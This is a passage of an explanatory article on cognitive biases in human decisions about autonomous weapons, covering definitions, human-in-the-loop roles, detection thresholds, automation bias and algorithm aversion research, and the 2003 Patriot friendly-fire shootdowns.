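# Human cognitive biases in decisions about autonomous weapons systems

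## Autonomous weapons, the decisions people make about them, and what counts as a bias

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and other military objects, and are now extending them to more kinds of target. People still decide whether to build a system, where to put it, what it may attack and how closely to watch it. Cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement, can distort any of these decisions.

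Governments have not yet settled the rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Two months later, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, gave government experts two years to draft an instrument. The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

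### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do, whatever they look like. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes how they work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or a radio signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. Nobody chooses the particular vehicle. The person who activated the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

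A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, notes that the predominant definition includes ordinary platforms that have existed for decades.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a distant pilot chooses the target and fires, even though it looks more like the popular picture of a killer robot than a landmine does. The drone may steer itself or keep its aim on a vehicle the pilot has designated, because the ICRC does not count autonomy in navigation or in locking on to a pre-defined target. Decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions for a person to accept or reject, also fall outside the definition, and the ICRC lists them as a separate application in *Artificial intelligence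 in military domain*. They still matter here because the person who approves a proposed target can misjudge it.

The difficult cases concern how specific the human choice has to be. Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count. An operator who orders an attack on the six tanks at a crossroads has therefore selected the targets, but if the order is to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres, the selection is left to the weapon.

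UN experts drew the line in much the same place. Their draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even where an operator has set the target's parameters. A UN transcript from September 2026 records the chair's reading that a weapon still counts if it picks objects from a class set by a human. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) compares the American, ICRC and UN wordings, and all three use the verbs "select" and "engage". Even so, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

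Writers who otherwise disagree about autonomous weapons agree that people, rather than the machine, make the decision to attack. The ICRC, which wants new binding limits, holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) rejects most objections to these weapons and argues that they only execute targeting rules that people programmed beforehand. On his account, whoever chose which kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack has decided to kill. If that is right, autonomy moves human judgement to an earlier point, where a mistake can have wider effects, because an error in a target profile can recur in every attack the weapon makes, while a soldier's error at the trigger affects one shot.

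### Human in, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to striking it. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the system can use force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system attacks without authorisation while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes.

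Ukraine's Avengers platform keeps people in the loop. It scans drone and camera feeds for enemy equipment, and people then validate the targets and allocate the munitions. (Strictly, Avengers is a decision-support system, since it fires nothing itself.)

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire naval gun that shoots at incoming missiles, can work with a human on the loop. Heller cites it as a long-standing autonomous weapon, and the ICRC notes that users of supervised close-in weapons like it can cancel or suspend an attack.

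The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is an example of a weapon with a human out of the loop. It circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives into the source. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) objected to classifying the Harpy as only semi-autonomous, since it selects and engages targets independently. The objection looks sound under the 2023 American wording, because "enemy radars" is a class of targets and no operator has selected a specific radar.

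These labels apply better to the way a weapon is used than to the weapon itself. Heller writes that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack without human intervention, but crews normally supervise them, and it is unclear whether anyone has used either fully autonomously. It is often impossible to tell from public information how much a person was involved in a given strike.

Officials also use "in the loop" loosely. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the revised doctrine as foreseeing a move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the usual terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical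 operational decisions. Directive 3000.09 sets a more flexible standard, requiring designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive's earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

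Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee good judgement. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that it creates a false sense of security, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". They broadly mean that a person should have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to make the decision themselves, though they disagree about what that requires.

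### Four decisions about one missile battery

An imaginary battery of interceptor missiles guards an air base. Its radar follows everything in the sky nearby, and its software classifies each track. The launchers can fire when the crew approves a shot or, in automatic mode, whenever a track fits the profile of an incoming missile. In automatic mode, the battery is an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop.

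Long before that, officials decide whether to build it. They have to estimate how likely a mass missile attack is, how well a crew would cope without automation, and how far test results will carry over to a war in which the enemy adapts. In the United States, three senior officials must ordinarily approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and it needs another senior approval before fielding. This battery would probably skip both reviews, because the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as the targets are equipment, not people. A saturation attack sends more missiles at once than defenders can handle one by one. Officials would then approve the battery through ordinary procurement, so its quality would depend more on their own estimates.

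Commanders choose when and where to field an autonomous weapon. The same software at the same setting puts many more people at risk beside an airport, where most tracked objects are airliners, than on a remote island with no civil aviation, where nearly everything fast and inbound may be hostile. The ICRC reports that militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers and similar measures keep them out, and it warns that current trends could erode those limits. In the United States, systems that require senior review need a new review if the operating environment or target set changes substantially. This implies that approval for one place is weak evidence that a system is acceptable in another.

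People also have to define what the battery may attack by specifying an incoming missile's speed, angle of descent and approximate radar echo size. A narrow profile lets an unfamiliar missile through, while a wide one may include a damaged aircraft hurrying home without its identification signal. Engineers and commanders set the profile using past data and what they expect the enemy to do, so if they expect the wrong thing, the battery will use a flawed profile in combat.

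For supervision, commanders decide whether the crew must approve each shot or may only veto it, how many screens one person watches, and how many seconds that person gets to decide. Designers choose what the screens show. Under the directive, trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, see its report of the system's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

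More human supervision does not always make a weapon safer. The Cipher Brief essay uses Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone to argue that in a saturation attack, requiring a person to approve every intercept can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than supervised autonomy would. The argument depends on human reaction time, and it weakens quickly once harmless aircraft are in the same airspace as the drones. It also assumes that earlier decisions were sound, since a crew with eight seconds to veto a shot can do little about a bad profile or a badly chosen site.

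### What counts as a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, meaning that the errors lean in one direction over many cases. The standard must be stated because calling a judgement distorted requires saying what an undistorted one would have been.

Heavy reliance on a machine is not in itself a bias. Kahn writes that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A pilot who follows this instruction relies on the machine almost completely, and that reliance is right when judged by accuracy.

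Accuracy, calibration and legal duty are all possible standards for judging a decision, and the same act can meet one and fail another. Suppose the battery's operator judges a track 90 per cent likely to be a missile, makes every check that time allows, and fires, but the track is a civilian aircraft. She was wrong by the standard of accuracy. Calibration concerns whether her stated confidence matches how often she is right. If nine in ten of the tracks she rates at 90 per cent are missiles, her judgement is well calibrated despite this error.

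The law sets another test. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The ICRC stresses that these duties bind the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack. On these facts, she may well have met them. If she had instead skipped a check she had time for and destroyed a real missile, her judgement would have been accurate, but she would arguably have failed in her duty.

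Showing a bias by any of these standards takes a record of many shots, or an experiment that puts many people in the same position. A tired operator who misreads altitudes too high as often as too low is making random mistakes, though they may kill someone. The same operator shows a bias if the misreadings lean towards "attack" whenever the base is on alert.

Value judgements are harder to separate from biases. A commander who accepts more civilian deaths to lose fewer of his own troops may understand the odds clearly. Others may think the choice monstrous, and the law may forbid it, but a better estimate of the facts would not necessarily change it. In practice, values can also affect estimates, since people who want a strike to go ahead can underestimate the harm without noticing. The test for bias is whether the estimate is skewed, regardless of what the person wants to do with it.

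"Bias" also has a technical meaning that concerns data. In its AI principles, the Department of Defense undertakes to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", where the word refers to the machine. If developers train a classifier on images that include few civilian aircraft of a certain type, it may mislabel that type because the data are skewed. Kahn separates this problem from the question of whether the system's users exercise sound judgement. The skew is a property of the dataset, even if its cause is psychological. For example, developers who expect only hostile traffic may collect mostly hostile examples. The skew can do more damage when an operator trusts the label.

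### Misses, false positives and the threshold between them

Each track has four possible outcomes for the battery. The table uses invented numbers for a month in which 20 of 1,000 tracks are missiles, with the battery first at a strict setting and then at a loose one.

| | The track is a missile (20) | The track is harmless (980) |
|---|---|---|
| **Battery treats it as a missile** | Correct detection: 14 strict, 19 loose | False positive: 2 strict, 40 loose |
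| **Battery treats it as harmless** | Miss, also called a false negative: 6 strict, 1 loose | Correct rejection: 978 strict, 940 loose |

The software scores each track for its resemblance to a missile, and the battery treats every track above a certain score, the threshold, as a target. Loosening the threshold here catches five more missiles but adds 38 false positives. Tightening it does the reverse, so reducing both errors at once requires an improvement such as a better radar, better software or more time to look. The results also depend heavily on the base rate, the share of real missiles among all the tracks. Harmless tracks are so common that they make up about two thirds of the battery's targets at the loose setting (40 of 59), even though the battery classifies 96 per cent of harmless tracks correctly.

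Where the threshold ought to sit depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a missile, *M* the harm of missing a missile and *F* the harm of firing at something harmless, and count correct actions as costing nothing. Holding fire then has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing does less expected harm when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

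If failing to fire at a missile is four times as bad as firing at something else, the battery should fire at anything more than 20 per cent likely to be a missile. The threshold rises to 80 per cent if firing at something else is four times as bad.

The formula separates values from beliefs. Two commanders may agree that a track is 40 per cent likely to be a missile but disagree about whether to fire because they weigh *M* and *F* differently. Psychologists who study detection call a readiness to answer "target" a response bias, but a low threshold may be reasonable when a miss would be catastrophic. A cognitive bias can distort *p*, as when a commander habitually gives a 60 per cent probability to the kind of track that turns out to be a missile 20 per cent of the time. It can also distort the forecast of the harm that either error would do.

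The Department of Defense openly accepts the trade-off. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and expressly not as never engaging targets. Deciding how many wrong shots are acceptable requires a value judgement. But a commander can be badly wrong about the factual question of how many the battery will fire at a given setting and place, for example by assuming that the number is small because there have been none yet.

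## Automation bias: relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants

A missile battery's crew shows automation bias if it fires at whatever its computer labels a missile, including aircraft the crew could have recognised from its own screens. Psychologists were studying the problem in aircraft cockpits by the early 1990s. It became urgent for the US Army in 2003, when Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

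### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave an influential definition of the bias as using a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental short cut. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a battery crew lets a missile through because the software did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong alert or recommendation even though other information contradicts it, as when a crew fires at an airliner because the software flagged it as a threat.

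The kind of error that leads to a wrong attack depends partly on the person's role. If a human in the loop must approve each attack, a wrong attack requires an error of commission. If the system can attack without approval, a supervisor on the loop can let a wrong attack happen by waiting for a warning that never comes.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a person who follows a machine into a mistake shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. Someone with the right training must have been able to recognise that evidence as contrary by making a proper effort. A reading three menus deep that nobody has time to open does not count, and they would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Two operators can therefore wrongly fire at the same mislabelled target when only one of them shows automation bias,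 because only that one had a usable reason to doubt the system's label.

Complacency is a closely related problem that affects how people monitor a machine, while automation bias affects the decision that follows. People who supervise a machine detect fewer malfunctions than people who do the same task by hand, because they watch less closely. Complacency and automation bias overlap, since an operator who has stopped checking the radar is likely to miss whatever the software misses.

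Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine may be rational when it reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check in a reasonable time. Whether deference is rational depends on how often the machine is right when it and the operator disagree, which can be very different from its overall accuracy. If the machine is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements, an operator who always defers to it will sometimes be wrong but is not biased. If it is right in only 40, she would do better to trust her own judgment.

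### Seeing the contrary evidence and firing anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

Suppose the battery's software labels a track as a missile, but a readout beside the label shows a speed typical of an airliner. An operator who fires without checking the readout shows weak automation bias. If she reads the speed, thinks the track looks like an airliner, and still fires because she assumes the computer is right, the bias is strong. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the first case as negligence and the second as deference, in which she treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than her own. The remedies would also differ, since a larger readout could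 help the first operator but would do little for the second, who has already read it.

The weak form is easy to find in experiments. In one cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. When the software gave wrong advice on simple cases, students made 33.3 per cent more errors of omission and 65.8 per cent more errors of commission than when they worked without advice, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

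Evidence for the strong form is thinner. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their earlier judgement. Accuracy improved in 29 of those cases, and in the other 38 the experts abandoned a correct assessment. Jovchevski and colleagues count these 38, about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, as strong automation bias. The experiment shows that experts sometimes defer to a machine, but chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29, so the result does not show that they defer too often.

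A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues offers better evidence because it had a control group. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. No lives were at stake, but the AI label led many players to act against their own judgement.

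Jovchevski and colleagues argue that low confidence in one's own judgement may explain why someone trusts a machine, but does not settle whether the machine deserves that trust. This is their answer to the objection that people who defer in this way simply lack confidence, and that it may be rational for an unsure person to follow a system with a good record. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was built on data with few gig workers, but still accepts its score for an applicant with an irregular income. Their answer is convincing when the operator knows of a particular weakness that applies to the case. It is much less convincing when she has only a vague unease, because such feelings are often wrong.

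### How reliance takes hold

Automation bias can develop without anyone deciding to trust a machine blindly, because it starts with saved effort. An operator who has to identify a track herself compares its speed, height, course and radio signals. Once software supplies an answer, she can make the same decision by reading one label. People tend to spend no more mental effort than a task seems to need, so she gradually comes to read the label instead of comparing the data.

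She then uses the time she saves to answer the radio or watch a second screen, and returns her attention to the track only when the machine prompts her. Divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found it among people with a single task, such as reading scans for cancer. Someone who looks at the contrary reading may still fail to take it in, or may give it too little weight. Researchers have limited evidence on which happens more often.

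Operators are more prone to automation bias when a machine is reliable, because each time it is right, checking it looks more like wasted work and they get less practice at recognising its failures. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) cites a classic 1993 study in which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected few of the failures of highly reliable automation. Frequent errors keep users alert, but after months without one, an operator may no longer expect the machine to fail. The paper also cites a 2007 study by Rovira and colleagues in which people using highly reliable systems made fewer correct decisions when the system recommended an action than when it only supplied information.

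Some people also trust a machine too much from the start. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human aid. Participants later learned that the automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but an explanation of why it might err still raised their trust in it. Telling operators why a system fails may therefore reassure them, even when the aim is to make them careful.

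### The flight-simulator studies

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated cockpits, where experimenters can give a false alarm and count how many people believe it. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots followed the advice, even though their instruments contradicted it. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

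Pilots can know the correct rule and still act on a false alert. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false message from the cockpit's engine-alerting system. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

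In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through flights with planted failures. When explaining their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. This should worry accident investigators, because an operator who says after a bad shot that the other readings agreed with the computer may be sincere but mistaken. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

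In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked whether people would have made the same errors without an automated aid. In a simulated flight task, some of the 80 students had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it outperformed those who had it.

Despite that result, an imperfect aid can still be useful. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a study for NASA, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. It attributed the errors of omission to the aid's presence rather than to general carelessness. But participants with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked. Whether a military user gains overall would depend on how often the aid fails and how much harm each failure does, since a small improvement on ordinary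 tracks might not outweigh shooting down one airliner.

Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias either. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In a later study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow them.

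These experiments compared groups with and without an aid, so they are good evidence that an aid can cause errors. But their error rates are a poor guide to how often soldiers would make such errors in combat, because the researchers planted the failures, no lives were at stake, and the most carefully controlled comparisons used students.

### When a human check adds little

If a weapon attacks only targets that a machine has proposed and a person has approved, a wrong attack requires two failures:

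*P*(wrong attack) = *P*(machine errs) × *P*(reviewer accepts the error).

The second probability covers only the cases in which the machine has erred. Suppose 10 per cent of its proposals are wrong. If a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of those errors, 9 per cent of all proposals still lead to wrong attacks, so her review removes very little of the risk. If she accepts only 20 per cent of them, the share falls to 2 per cent.

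A low figure does not prove that the reviewer judges proposals well, because she could get one by rejecting nearly all of them. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical proposals, 900 for real targets and 100 for things that are not.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Real targets approved | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of everything | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Approves 20% of everything | 20 | 180 | 10% |
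| Approves 20% of wrong targets and 90% of real ones | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

The first two reviewers change the number of attacks, but the proportion of wrong ones stays the same as in the machine's proposals. Only the third can tell right proposals from wrong ones. An armed force that wants to know whether human approval reduces the proportion of wrong attacks therefore needs to measure separately how often reviewers approve wrong proposals and how often they approve right ones, because an overall approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are judging proposals well or approving them automatically.

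The formula also shows how a better machine can lead to more wrong attacks. Suppose engineers reduce its error rate from 10 to 4 per cent, and the reviewer, now trusting it more, accepts 60 per cent of its errors instead of 20 per cent. Wrong attacks then rise from 2 to 2.4 per cent of proposals. These numbers are invented, and in practice the improvement might easily outweigh the loss of vigilance, but finding out requires testing the machine and its users together.

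Adding a second reviewer can reduce wrong attacks, but how much depends on whether the two judge independently, which is hard to achieve. If each independently accepts 20 per cent of errors, wrong attacks fall to 10% × 20% × 20%, or 0.4 per cent. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved the target may take the approval as evidence and look less carefully. If she then accepts 80 per cent of the errors that reach her, the result is 1.6 per cent, four times as high. Hiding the first reviewer's answer helps only partly, because two people looking at the same misleading screen will tend to make the same mistake.

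There is little experimental evidence that having a crewmate protects against automation bias. In a separate study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong directions.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors towards them. In its semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person gives the order to fire. In its automatic mode, it fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites 2002 Army guidance that made automatic mode the default. In some of the 2003 incidents, though, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified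 track.

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the main combat phase of the war. Nine were successful against Iraqi ballistic missiles and the other two hit friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report on how people worked with the system.

#### The Tornado

The first shootdown happened at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. A Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them.

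The battery's crew had one obvious way to check the track, an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically by radio. They sent the query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. They fired, believing they were acting in self-defence, and killed both men in the Tornado.

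Technical faults explain much of this. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, which the cockpit may not have displayed. A working encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The aircraft could also have identified itself through a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.

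Other causes lay in earlier human decisions. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land happened to fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft. Planners had routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriots could shoot. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

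The argument that automation bias was involved is based on how Patriot crews were trained. They learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on identifying false alarms. The inquiry judged that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Even so, the shot is not a clear example of biased judgement by the crew. Jovchevski and colleagues write that Patriot operators in 2003 followed the system's classifications although they had noticed that some displays were wrong, which would be close to strong automation bias. A press account reprinted by the AI Incident Database lends this some support, quoting a reporter embedded with another battery who said its operators were seeing false missile tracks and wondering whether they were real. But the British summary mentions no such warning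 to the crew that hit the Tornado, and the one check they made agreed with the computer. Waiting would have been the best way to get contrary evidence, though it could have killed them if the missile had been real. US Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

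#### The F/A-18

The second shootdown looks more like a failure of human checking. On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same aircraft, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. Headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

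Central Command's published summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), says the matching reports made everyone involved "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same hostile missile. The agreement raised their confidence far more than it should have, because the three groups had not reached their conclusions separately. Headquarters worked from the first battery's report, and all three groups used the same kind of system, which was known to misclassify tracks.

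It is harder to say how much of the error was due to automation bias. Hawley records that the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, but the summary did not explain how a plane came to look like a much faster missile. Without knowing what was on the screens, nobody outside the inquiry can tell which contrary signs the operators missed. The Post's account does not give the time they had. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the summary did not specify which ones. If so, some of the blame belongs to that breach, whereas the Tornado's crew had followed their procedures.

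#### Trust the Army had taught

The strongest evidence of misplaced trust concerns the Army as an institution. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. The system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of unquestioning trust in it. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had decayed because their training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

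The conditions in Iraq made this trust especially dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks. But the crews faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile labels alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of the labels would have been wrong. An operator could see such a system classify thousands of aircraft correctly and still have good reason to doubt each missile label.

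Hawley finds automation bias among the Patriot operators but warns against putting too much of the blame on them. They largely did what the Army had trained them to do. Engineers, trainers and commanders had decided years earlier how far crews should trust the machine, and had test results showing that it made mistakes.

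## Algorithm aversion, and what experiments on target identification found

People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its output even though the evidence favours following it. This is called algorithm aversion. In the missile battery, an operator might dismiss a correct missile warning because the software raised a false alarm last week. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. They cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

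Overriding a machine is not always a sign of aversion. An operator who knows that her software mislabels aircraft during sandstorms has a good reason to ignore its labels during one.

### Two separate error rates

It is tempting to treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposite ends of one scale, so that a crew with little of one must have a lot of the other. But a person can follow bad advice only when the machine is wrong, and reject good advice only when it is right. Researchers therefore need two rates:

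automation bias ≈ *P*(person follows the advice | the advice is wrong)

algorithm aversion ≈ *P*(person rejects the advice | the advice is right).

(The rates are approximate measures of the biases, since someone can reject correct advice for a sensible reason.)

An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If she follows 20 per cent of the advice that contradicts her instead of 70 per cent, she accepts less of the wrong advice but rejects 80 per cent of the right advice instead of 30 per cent. An operator who can read the radar well enough to judge the advice might accept 10 per cent of the wrong advice and reject only 15 per cent of the right advice. Because low automation bias can occur with either high or low aversion, an experiment has to measure both bias and aversion.

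Calibrated trust is reliance that matches a system's accuracy in the current conditions. Suppose that when the software and its operator disagree, the software is right 95 per cent of the time if the radar picture is clear, but only half the time if an enemy is jamming the radar. An operator with calibrated trust nearly always follows the software when the picture is clear and gives its label almost no weight under jamming. Another operator who follows it three quarters of the time in all conditions might have the same average rate of reliance, but would reject good advice when the picture is clear and accept bad advice under jamming.

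### After people see a machine err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper whose subtitle states their finding: "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err." Avoiding a machine that makes mistakes is sometimes wise, but not when the person replacing it would make more. If the battery's software classifies 95 per cent of tracks correctly and an unaided operator manages 85 per cent, the software will make about five mistakes in 100 tracks. An operator who sees one of them and goes back to relying on her own judgement will make about 15. The mistake would justify her distrust only if it showed that the software was much worse than she had thought, or had a particular fault likely to recur.

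People distrust AI more after it fails, even when it is normally very reliable, according to a 2014 study by Alvarado-Valencia and Barrero cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Since long periods without errors encourage automation bias, a crew could trust its software too much for months and then too little after one conspicuous failure.

The way a machine responds to its own error can also affect how much people trust it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot made an obvious mistake and then reacted with humanlike facial expressions and speech. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version of the same robot that had made no mistake. Visible errors may therefore fail to teach users how far to trust a machine.

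### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the experiments on military target identification. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had to check the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of either ten or seven seconds. In the five easier rounds, the picture still showed enough to work out the answer, but in the harder rounds a feature could be completely hidden.

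Participants first gave their own answer, then received a recommendation, and could either keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn varied the recommendation in three ways:

- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The survey described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing them.
- The recommendation was correct or incorrect.

These made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answer.

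The main outcome was switching, meaning that a participant's final answer differed from the first. Switching differs from automation bias because it includes proper uses of the aid, such as when someone mistakes an enemy aircraft for a friendly one and changes her answer after a correct recommendation. A high switching rate shows that advice influences people, but not whether they were right to follow it.

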